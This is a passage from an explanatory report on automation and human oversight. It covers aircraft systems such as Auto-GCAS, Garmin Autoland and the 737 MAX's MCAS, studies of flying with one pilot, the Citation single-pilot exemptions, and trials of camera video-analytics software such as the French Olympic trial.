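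The count of saves is better evidence than most claims of prevented accidents, because recorded flight data show how close the aircraft came to the ground. It still requires a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done. A conscious pilot might sometimes have pulled up a moment later, so the clearest cases involve unconscious pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the system rolled an allied pilot's F-16 upright after he blacked out during a training manoeuvre. Air Force Reserve Command cites a 2001 crash in which an aircraft without the system flew into the ground, killing a test pilot and a photographer.

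Airliners would be harder to protect in this way. An F-16 can pull up at about five times the force of gravity, but an airliner is designed for only half that, so it would have to start pulling up much earlier. At that point the crew might well be planning a normal turn away from the mountain, so the system would intervene unnecessarily more often.

### An aircraft that lands itself in an emergency

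Garmin developed Autoland for small aircraft, which may have only one pilot and passengers who cannot fly. The system takes control of the aircraft, selects an airport, reports its actions to air traffic control and lands. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start automatically. The FAA first certified it in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft in service now have it, according to King Air Magazine.

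Garmin Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* that a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland then landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. In *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025), Thurber quotes Garmin confirming that the landing was successful, and adds that the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day.

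The two pilots, who had no passengers, had put on oxygen masks and chosen to leave the system engaged, according to heise online. Early reports suggested that the system had rescued helpless people. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quoted an FAA statement that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* reflected the early account in its headline, and AVweb later added that the crew had made a conscious decision.

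The flight is therefore good evidence that Autoland can complete a real landing among other traffic, but not that it saved anyone. The pilots' choice was still reasonable, because lack of oxygen impairs judgement before a person notices it, and the two of them could have felt well while impaired.

A single success also shows very little about reliability, because even a system that works only one time in 20 could succeed on its first attempt. It would take about 300 successes in a row to show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that a system works at least 99 times in 100. Real emergencies are too rare to provide that many soon, so most of the evidence has to come from tests.

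Emergency landing systems can be held to a lower safety standard than automatic landing in fog, because the alternative is worse. An airline crew who find the fog too thick can fly elsewhere, so an automatic landing has to be about as safe as diverting. If the only pilot is unconscious, a system that lands safely nine times in ten saves most of the people who would otherwise die. But it must almost never take over from a healthy pilot who does not want it.

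### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system acted on readings from one faulty sensor, and Boeing had counted on the pilots to stop it.

The MAX's engines, which were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, tended to lift the nose when the wing was already at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier models. When a sensor indicated a steep angle during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If the pilot corrected the trim with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

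Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and counter it. FAA guidance allowed it to assume they would respond within about four seconds. The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one, so if Boeing had been more cautious about how pilots would respond, it would have had to use the second sensor.

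On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in Indonesia, a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's stall warning shook his control column from takeoff onward, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset it. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

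The aircraft had behaved the same way the evening before. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. So the response Boeing expected was possible, but the crew took minutes to find it. That delay should have been a warning that the next crew might not find it.

Indonesia's investigators concluded in their 2019 report that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong, although those assumptions followed the industry guidelines of the time. They also criticised the dependence on a single sensor, the missing information, and maintenance and crew errors. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column and several other alerts that the airline crews did. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that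 a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did switch off the electric trim, but the engines were still at takeoff power, and the plane was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the tail back by hand. The recorded data show that the electric trim then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report of 2022 blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed but objected that the report neglected the crew's part, including the high speed. The two positions are compatible, because a design that needs a better-prepared crew whenever one sensor breaks is a bad one, even if such a crew might have survived.

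US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once for each steep-angle event and cannot move the tail too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the control column. The FAA also required training in a simulator, which Boeing had worked to avoid.

MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off when they disagree, because it cannot determine which reading is false. This fail-passive design is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. European regulators still pressed for a third source of the angle, calculated from other measurements, which could identify the faulty sensor and prevent a false stall warning.

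The crashes changed certification more widely. In 2024, following an instruction from Congress, the FAA issued guidance that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and the pilot response times they assume. They should also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. They still do not have to give a probability of crew error, so they can again treat a pilot as certain to respond, but they now have to state and defend that assumption.

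### What regulators have said about AI in the cockpit

A 2026 paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI into four levels by how much of the work remains with a person.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information | Does not deal with it directly |
| 1 | Assists with information or decisions | Decides |
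| 2 | Makes some decisions or acts automatically | Works with the AI and oversees it |
| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and address how developers should show that a system is reliable, how people will work with it, and ethics. They apply to systems that learn from data, with other kinds to follow (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA plans a second proposal that will adapt the general rules to each branch of aviation.

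In June 2026, EASA also released draft technical guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations where the person is elsewhere or absent. The ten systems that EASA selected for a conference in Cologne in September are more modest. One is an assistant that helps a crew compare options in an unusual situation, and Ryan quotes its maker as saying that the pilot "remains the decision-maker".

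In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in flight, and proposes starting with low-risk uses. It also advises against describing AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it.

Neither regulator can simply apply the old failure-rate calculations to a neural network, because it has no parts with known failure rates and its errors depend on how closely a situation resembles its training data. Two networks trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, so using one to check the other might catch few errors.

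Level 2 rules depend on a pilot to oversee automatic decisions. The pilot can do this well only if the system clearly indicates its errors and leaves time to respond. Level 3 would not depend on the pilot's oversight, but its developers would have to show that the system can detect its own failures and keep working, as a fail-operational autopilot does for the last 200 feet of a landing.

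## Evidence on flying with one pilot instead of two

Some autopilots can finish a landing without the crew's help, and Garmin Autoland can land a small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. Manufacturers have therefore asked whether an airliner still needs two pilots at the controls throughout a flight. The answer depends on how much of what the second pilot adds could be replaced by a machine or someone on the ground.

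### What the second pilot adds

The second pilot checks the first one's decisions, shares the work, and takes over if the first falls ill or asleep.

Accident records show the benefit of a second pilot most clearly in cases of illness. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a European study of single-pilot operations, cites US data from the 1980s. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of an incapacitated pilot, and 32 people died, all of them on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. The on-demand count may be incomplete, because a lone pilot who passes out briefly and recovers may never report it.

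Airline pilots aged 55 to 65 have around a one-in-a-million chance of sudden, complete incapacitation, presumably per flight hour. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic system failure is one in a billion. A lone pilot would therefore fail about 1,000 times too often to meet that limit, unless a machine could land the aircraft.

Milder impairment is much more common. European pilots in one survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include pilots who were simply exhausted. A tired pilot may still talk and operate the controls, so a colleague can take a while to notice. In a 1971 simulator study, crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds.

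### Why two pilots miss the same things

A second pilot would be an excellent check if the two made mistakes independently. If each pilot missed one event in four, as experienced pilots did with altitude callouts in a simulator, two independent pilots would both miss only one event in 16, and three would all miss only one in 64. Yet all three pilots in the cockpit of Asiana 214 failed to notice in time that their speed was falling.

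Pilots in the same cockpit read the same instruments, so one false reading can mislead both. They have often worked the same night, and a conversation or a faulty light distracts them together. Each may also assume that the other is watching. If *p* is the chance that one pilot misses an event and *ρ* is the correlation between the two pilots' misses, the chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

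If *p* is 25 per cent and the correlation is 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, both pilots miss the same event about 16 per cent of the time. The second pilot then catches a little over a third of what the first one misses, instead of three-quarters. This is still better than having a lone pilot check their own work, because someone who has misunderstood a clearance or a chart will usually misunderstand it again when rereading it.

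### The European study of one pilot in cruise

In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked the European regulator, EASA, to look at reduced crews, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. EASA went on to study two proposals. The more modest one, extended minimum-crew operations, would have two pilots fly the takeoff and landing but let one rest during cruise while the other stayed alone at the controls. The aim is to use fewer pilots on long flights, which often carry extra crew so that pilots can take turns resting.

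European rules already let one pilot fly while the other takes a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Under the new proposal, one pilot would be alone for two hours or more.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes an EU-funded study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and the grogginess that follows sleep. The other used an A350 simulator to study normal flights and equipment failures. The researchers then compared how one pilot and two pilots would handle a list of situations, such as a fire, a fuel leak or a sick passenger.

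The experiments partly supported the manufacturers. Pilots who were alone in the A320 simulator rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews also dealt with an engine fire equally well with or without an interrupted rest beforehand. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test the worst case, in which a fire starts while one pilot is asleep.

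Staying awake was a bigger problem than workload. Eighty per cent of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots at the controls said they were bored throughout. One person can do all the work more easily when the cruise is quiet, but the quiet and having nobody to talk to make it harder to stay alert.

If the lone pilot fell asleep or became ill, a person or instrument would have to detect it. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Eye-tracking cameras may struggle with sunglasses or poor light, and software that checks for unusual control inputs has little data during cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes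 on average, compared with about 90 seconds for a second pilot in the next seat. Cargo flights may have no flight attendants.

The resting pilot may not be much help at first. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking, and that people are poor judges of whether they have recovered. Pilots in the simulator were supposed to wait before rejoining the flight, but most found this hard to do when something was going wrong, and thought it especially unrealistic for a captain. Crews also said it was difficult to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. If the cabin lost pressure rapidly at 35,000 feet, a person might have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

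The lone pilot also had nobody to check their decisions. In one test, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. This is a single case, but automation is least likely to catch this kind of error, because the aircraft was working properly and would have flown to either airport. The researchers thought a computer could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.

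The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in, in case of turbulence. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits, but the planned periods alone at the controls lasted two and a half hours. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the controls to someone who had just woken up.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. This is a weaker claim than saying it is dangerous. Because the researchers used today's cockpits as their reference and manufacturers had not given them details of the systems they planned to add, the study could not test the aircraft that manufacturers have in mind. But a manufacturer that wants the rule changed has to prove its case, and manufacturers could not do that while withholding the details.

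### What happened after the study

In 2017 Airbus said that some of its aircraft would have the technology needed to fly with fewer pilots by 2025, and it worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan to fly long routes with reduced crews by then. Forbes BiH reports that EASA has since moved its timetable to about 2030 and limited its rulemaking to flights with one pilot during cruise, leaving out flights with a single pilot from takeoff to landing.

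EASA now plans to develop a "smart cockpit" for crews of two that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. It will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves beneficial on ordinary two-pilot flights. EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) links the pause to opposition from unions and says Airbus will probably continue its research.

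Testing the equipment with two pilots on board is sensible, because each pilot can report when the other seems unwell or half asleep, and engineers can check whether the system detected it. At the rate in the pilots' survey, 100,000 flight hours would include about 200 cases of subtle impairment. Those hours would probably not include any sudden collapses, so evidence on those would still have to come from simulators.

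### The Citation exemptions

Some small jets already fly with one pilot. European and US regulators have approved models after testing their cockpits with one person at the controls, often on condition that the autopilot is working. Older Cessna Citations needed two pilots, but from 1984 the FAA granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly some of them alone, according to *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026). The FAA ended these exemptions in September 2026.

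Ryan (2026) reports in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* that the FAA began a wide review in 2024, after finding that some organisations were training pilots under another organisation's single-pilot exemption. The agency found incomplete records, training on devices the exemptions did not allow, and improper pilot tests, some with falsified records. Of the 14 exemption holders it reviewed, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended.

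The FAA also examined 18 years of accidents and found that exempted Citations flown by one pilot had accidents at about twice the rate of Citation models approved for one pilot. Both groups had only one pilot, so the comparison does not measure the effect of adding a second. To measure that, the FAA would have had to compare the same models flown by one pilot and by two.

The comparison is also a poor measure of how dangerous the exempted flights were, because the FAA counted accidents per aircraft instead of per flight hour. The exempted jets had the same accident rate per hour as the others if they flew twice as many hours a year, but four times the rate if they flew half as many.

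Crew size is also uncertain, and the FAA made what it called conservative assumptions about how many pilots were on board, according to National Law Review (2026). For example, if the pilot was certainly alone in 20 accidents and might have been alone in ten others, counting those ten would raise the single-pilot accident rate by half. The number of aircraft flown by one pilot is probably just as hard to establish, because permission to fly alone was an entry in the pilot's logbook and was not tied to a particular aircraft.

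The exempted jets were also older designs with cockpits intended for two people, while the comparison group included the newer Mustang and CitationJet families. Comparing the exempted jets only with single-pilot versions of the same early Citations would remove some of this difference. The German report describes the FAA's comparison this way, but both US accounts include the newer jets.

Poor training could explain much of the remaining gap. The FAA cited a May 2025 crash near San Diego that killed all six people on board, and said the pilot had received an improper proficiency check six months earlier. It also cited a December 2025 crash in Statesville, North Carolina, that killed seven people. A second licensed pilot was on board, but he was not qualified to act as co-pilot on that aircraft. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of either crash.

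These weaknesses don't make the FAA's decision wrong, because an exemption is supposed to be as safe as the rule it replaces, and the agency could not rely on a scheme in which people falsified tests. But the accident figures are weak evidence of how safely a well-trained pilot could fly alone in a suitable cockpit.

Two operators' groups asked for a delay of at least 90 days and complained that the FAA had not released its accident data (AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). In October the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, acknowledged that the decision had seemed abrupt but said it was based on years of data (AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026)). He was willing to consider allowing single-pilot flying again with extra training and approved aircraft modifications, but announced no change in policy (AVweb's *Bedford Open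 to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*).

### What manufacturers and unions argue

Supporters of smaller crews point out that airliners have already lost most of their cockpit staff. In the 1950s a crew could include a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots. Aircraft can now descend automatically after losing cabin pressure, and some can fly a collision-avoidance manoeuvre without the pilot. Very little happens in cruise, and controlled rest already leaves one pilot in charge for up to 45 minutes. The workload ratings from the A320 simulator are probably the best evidence for smaller crews. Still, earlier reductions removed people with specialised jobs and left two pilots to check each other, so they do not show that removing one of those pilots would be equally safe.

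Manufacturers also argue that smaller crews would save airlines money and ease a shortage of pilots. The savings depend on limits on duty time, because an airline gains little from letting one pilot sleep while another flies if it must still carry the same number of pilots. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators would extend these limits, so they did not expect airlines to save money. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training. Flying alone could also make it harder to train good pilots, since junior pilots learn partly by working beside experienced ones.

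The unions' best evidence is the 51 incapacitated airline pilots whose colleagues brought the aircraft back safely. They can also cite the equipment malfunctions that crews handle on about a fifth of ordinary flights. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation body that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for the absence of one. It also questioned whether anyone could ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level.

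The European study concluded that flying with one pilot could not at present be shown to be as safe as flying with two, but it left open the possibility that new technology would change this. An aircraft that could reliably land itself would weaken the argument that a second pilot is needed in case the first falls ill, since it could do what the 51 colleagues did. There would still be a case for a second pilot to check decisions, because automatic landing does not help if the pilot has chosen the wrong airport.

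Manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that are cheaper to operate, and unions have an interest in protecting their members' jobs. According to the FLYER report on the European study, Europe's main group of pilots' unions considers the idea of flying with one pilot stalled only for now.

### Help from the ground

Another proposal is to put the second pilot on the ground. A ground operator would not breathe the same smoke or be tired from the same night flight as the pilot, so the two should be less likely to make the same mistakes. But the operator would depend on a data link that could fail or be attacked, and would see many of the same sensor readings as the pilot, so a wrong reading could mislead both.

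Rutten and colleagues point out that giving each flight its own ground operator would save nothing and would make it harder for the pilot and operator to communicate. In the cheaper version, one operator supervises several flights and concentrates on a single aircraft when its pilot needs help. The operator is then in much the same position as someone watching too many camera feeds.

The table assumes that the operator looks at each aircraft in turn for 30 seconds and that a dangerous deviation lasts one minute. It also assumes that each aircraft needs the operator's full attention for 1 per cent of its flying time, at times unrelated to when the other aircraft need it.

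| Aircraft per operator | Chance of looking at the right aircraft during the deviation | Chance that the operator is already helping another aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 75% | 3% |
| 10 | 30% | 9% |
| 20 | 15% | 17% |

An airline could solve most of the problem in the last column by pooling its operators. With ten operators for 100 aircraft, only one would be busy on average, and all ten would almost never be busy at once. This works only if the aircraft need help at different times. If a storm closed a major airport and 30 aircraft had to divert, 20 of the pilots would have no one to help them. Interference with satellite navigation could also affect many aircraft at once.

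Pooling doesn't help with anything in the middle column. An operator can help a pilot who calls, but a pilot who is unconscious or unaware of having made a mistake won't call. The airline would need software to detect those cases and alert the operator, who would then have to understand an unfamiliar flight within seconds or minutes. By contrast, at an ordinary change of shift, the proposal allows a new operator five or ten minutes to watch the traffic beside the outgoing operator.

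An airliner with one pilot from takeoff to landing would have even less time to spare. If the pilot collapsed just after takeoff, the aircraft would have to detect it almost instantly, then choose an airport and land by itself. Rutten and colleagues conclude that such an aircraft would need to be almost fully autonomous. Its pilot would spend most of the flight monitoring the automation and would be needed mainly to make decisions when something unforeseen happened. The pilot would have to do this alone, and Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people do this kind of job badly.

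## Trials of software that selects what camera operators see

SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 security cameras, 50,000 of them on trains, and a few dozen people to watch them. Even if they were all on duty at once, each would have more than a thousand feeds to watch. These figures come from *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the Comité d'évaluation, a committee set up under French law to evaluate a trial of video analytics around the Paris Olympics. Railways and police forces hope that such software can direct operators to the few pictures worth looking at.

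### How much each system takes over

Recording leaves all the live watching to the operator, but lets an investigator go back to an incident that everyone missed. RATP, the Paris public transport operator, keeps footage from most of its 14,000 cameras for three days and from 1,500 of them for seven, so if a victim reports a theft on the fourth day, the recording will usually be gone. RATP still holds more than a million hours of video at any moment, and an investigator needs to know when and where an incident happened to find it. Search software can help by looking for a person's general shape or clothing colour.

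A blank-screen control room keeps its monitors dark until a door contact, fence sensor or infrared beam is triggered, then shows the view from the nearest camera. Operators no longer have to stare at empty corridors, but they depend completely on the sensors. They cannot tell a broken sensor from a quiet night, because the monitors stay dark in both cases.

Motion detection needs no separate sensors. It compares each frame with earlier ones and raises an alarm when enough of the picture changes. It suits a fenced yard where nothing should move at night, although rain, shadows and swaying branches can set it off. On a busy street, it would raise alarms continually.

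Video analytics software is designed to recognise what is moving, such as a person on a railway track. Developers have to train it on many examples of each kind of event it should report.

Language-and-vision models take over the most of the operator's work. They can describe a scene in words or answer a question about it, so an operator could ask for pictures of anyone who seems hurt without a developer collecting thousands of clips of injured people. They can also describe things that are not there. The Comité d'évaluation expected them to perform very well but to be complicated to regulate. They need much more computing power than a simple detector, so a designer might run them only on clips a detector has selected. Used this way, the models can remove false alerts but cannot find anything the detector missed.

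### From a frame to an alert

A typical detector takes several frames a second from a camera and passes them through a neural network. The network draws a rectangle around each object it detects and gives it a label, such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards rectangles that score below a threshold and merges those that probably show the same object. It then links the rectangles from one frame to the next, so that it counts somebody walking across the picture only once.

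An alert also depends on rules set for each camera. The installer outlines an area of the picture, such as the edge of a track, and decides how long a person must stay inside it to trigger an alert. For an abandoned bag, the rule might be that nobody has stood near it for a minute. Raising the confidence threshold or lengthening the wait reduces false alerts but causes more misses, as happens when a human watcher becomes more reluctant to raise an alarm.

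The software has to wait before reporting a detection because it makes so many decisions. At ten frames a second, it examines 864,000 frames a day from each camera. If it wrongly detected something in one frame in 10,000, it would make about 86 mistakes a day. Requiring a detection to last two seconds removes most brief errors, but not persistent ones, such as mistaking a puddle for a bag all afternoon.

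In the French trial, the outlines caused many false alerts. A camera picture is flat, so the head and chest of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the track. The outlines also no longer match the scene if someone knocks or turns the camera. The trial therefore used fixed cameras, or movable ones locked in place. This is a disadvantage for a control room, because operators find many more incidents on cameras they can turn and zoom. Cannes has 997 cameras, most of them movable, and used only 17 in the trial.

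### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose a network has 1,000 cameras, each of which produces one false alert a day. The control room receives about 42 false alerts an hour, or one every 86 seconds. If two real incidents happen each day and the software detects 90 per cent of them, it raises 1.8 real alerts a day among 1,000 false ones. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

*rs*/(*rs* + *nf*),

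where *r* is the number of real incidents a day, *s* the share that the software detects, *n* the number of cameras and *f* the number of false alerts per camera per day.

| False alerts per camera | False alerts in the control room | Alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One a day | 42 an hour | 1 in 557 |
| One every 10 days | 4 an hour | 1 in 57 |
| One every 100 days | 10 a day | 1 in 7 |

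With one false alert per camera per day, an operator would dismiss about 333 false alerts in an eight-hour shift, and many shifts would contain no real alerts. The operator would still be watching for a rare event, in a queue of clips instead of on a wall of screens, and would probably dismiss some real alerts because of the prevalence effect. Some Paris police operators in the French trial asked for a sound with each alert so that they would not have to watch the alert screen constantly.

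The software could still be a great improvement. If the operator wrongly dismissed 30 per cent of the real alerts, the software and operator together would catch 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, of the incidents. An operator without the software who looked at each of 1,000 feeds for two seconds would have about a 1 per cent chance of looking at the right feed during a 20-second incident.

A second program could check the alerts before the operator sees them. If it removed 95 per cent of the false alerts and kept 95 per cent of the real ones, about one alert in 30 would be real. The two programs together would detect about 86 per cent of incidents instead of 90, which would be worthwhile if operators became less likely to dismiss real alerts.

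### The Home Office's i-LIDS tests

These calculations depend on knowing how many incidents the software detects. To measure this, the UK Home Office built a library of test footage in the 2000s called the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems, or i-LIDS. It included scenes of people approaching a fence, badly parked vehicles and abandoned bags. Developers could use part of the library to build and test their products, but the Home Office kept the rest for its own evaluations so that they could not adjust their products to the final test.

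The scoring combined recall (*R*), the share of events that the software detected, with precision (*P*), the share of its alerts that were correct:

*F* = (α + 1)*RP*/(*R* + α*P*).

A larger α gives more weight to recall. This suits software that marks recordings for later search, because an investigator can skip a wrong mark without sending a guard anywhere. Software that alerts an operator immediately needs a better balance between recall and precision.

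The Home Office knew when every event occurred, so it could count misses. But a test library has to contain many events, so precision looks much higher in tests than it will be in use. Software that caught 90 of 100 events in a day of test footage and raised one false alert would have a precision of 99 per cent. With the same detection and false alert rates on the network of 1,000 cameras above, its precision would be 0.2 per cent.

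### The French Olympic trial

A law of May 2023 let French police and transport operators try video analytics at sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The law allowed software to look for eight kinds of situation, but not to recognise faces or use other biometric data. The interior ministry also chose software that did not keep learning after installation.

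France's national testing laboratory compared five products on footage prepared by the ministry. The Paris police, RATP and SNCF then used software from Wintics, and Cannes used software from Videtics. The trials covered 33 events, about 70 places and about 800 cameras between April and December 2024. The Comité d'évaluation found that results in real use differed from laboratory results because of weather, lighting, crowds and camera positions.

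The table gives the main counts. "Relevant" means that the operator considered the alert useful for security, beyond being technically correct.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False | Relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 21% | 11 |
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | SNCF, 56 days of use | 893 | 26% | Not given |
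| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 12% | 1 |
| Dense crowd | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 10% | Not given |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0% | Not given |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 78% | 2 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 62% | 21 |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 alerts | Not given |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | None | Not given |

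The software was good at detecting people in forbidden areas, and the committee thought it most useful for this. But it could not distinguish trespassers from authorized maintenance workers, which helps explain why RATP found only 11 of its 1,222 correct intrusion alerts relevant. Detecting movement in the wrong direction also worked well for the Paris police. At the Nice–Cannes marathon, however, the software had the permitted direction reversed, and nobody corrected the error before the race ended.

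The low false alert rate for dense crowds is less impressive than it looks. Operators often set the threshold very high, for instance at more than ten people with a density above five per square metre. They had also sent staff to the places where crowds formed, so they learned little from the alerts, and none led to an intervention. SNCF reported that all five of its crowd alerts during the Olympics were correct, but this is weak evidence. If each alert had only a 55 per cent chance of being correct, all five would still be correct about one time in 20.

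The software's alerts for sudden crowd movements remain almost untested. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received none during the Olympics. The software also sometimes mistook people walking calmly in the same direction for a running crowd.

Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from reflections, puddles and changes in the light. Another 81 alerts correctly identified cleaning equipment, and the remaining 21 were relevant. The software could not recognise individuals, which protects privacy but causes misses, because any passer-by standing near an abandoned bag could look like its owner. Better detection would be valuable, because SNCF cordons off areas around some 14,000 unattended objects a year.

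Fire and fall detection were almost useless. The programs classified headlights, illuminated signs and sunlit fountains as fires. They also had trouble distinguishing people who had fallen from people who had lain down, and in Cannes the software detected a kerb as a person on the ground. The Paris police abandoned fall detection before using it operationally.

Only Cannes tested gun detection. At the film festival in May, the software raised alerts for people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and missed some guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. It improved later in the year, after the city chose cameras mounted lower and adjusted the settings, and detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol. The only alert in Cannes that sent officers to check a scene was for a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

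### Too many alerts and few interventions

During the film festival, the 17 cameras in Cannes produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about 168 per camera per day. The single police officer on each shift received an average of about two alerts a minute. Officers never dealt with almost a third of the alerts, and none of those they checked required anyone to go to the scene. Cannes later raised the alert thresholds, and its officers became much more positive about the system.

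RATP's operators had a far more manageable load during the Olympics, with 2,085 alerts in 20 days from up to 300 feeds at a time. They checked alerts in a separate room, in pairs when they were unsure, and passed 14 of them, about one in 150, to the security control centre. That rate is better than the one in 557 calculated above, but still low enough for operators to expect every alert to be useless.

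The Comité d'évaluation called the number of interventions extremely low for the money and equipment involved. The Paris police made one, SNCF made seven, including three before the Olympics, and RATP made a few. The committee attributed this mainly to the exceptional number of police, guards and volunteers, who would have noticed most problems themselves. The software was more useful in places with few staff, such as an uninhabited island near the Olympic site at Vaires-sur-Marne.

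But an alert is useful only if someone can respond to it. SNCF did not use the software in stations where the nearest guard would take several minutes to reach a person crossing the tracks. It also left out the stations near the Stade de France, which already had plenty of staff. The software is therefore most useful in stations with too few staff to notice an incident but enough to deal with it.

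Most users welcomed the system, and five of the six SNCF video operators who answered a survey wanted the trials to continue. But one police operator said it might be "the future, not the present". Users can judge how easy the software is to use, but their approval is weak evidence of how much it misses.

### Finding out what the software missed

The French operators rarely measured how many events the software missed. SNCF compared the alerts with incidents reported by staff, but staff had reported none of the relevant kind on the cameras and dates it checked. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols, and the police confirmed at the committee's request that no others had entered the area. The software therefore missed no patrols, but two are too few to estimate a detection rate.

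The committee would have liked staff to test the software by leaving bags, entering forbidden areas and simulating fires. This would take fairly few trials. If staff entered a forbidden area 59 times and the software detected every entry, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 95 per cent of such entries. The trials would have to cover rain, darkness and crowds, because results from clear days would show little about how well the software works in those conditions.

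Such a test would also help buyers check vendors' claims. A buyer who sees only the alerts can calculate precision but not recall, so a vendor can make its product look better by raising the threshold until false alerts almost disappear, even though the product then misses more incidents. Vendors do not always exaggerate. Wintics declined to develop gun detection because it thought its software was not good enough, and it acknowledged that its fall detection was weak.

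### The snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, the gun-detection software Omnilert raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police officers pointed guns at Taki Allen, a student there, and handcuffed and searched him. Allen had only a Doritos bag, The Baltimore Banner reported.

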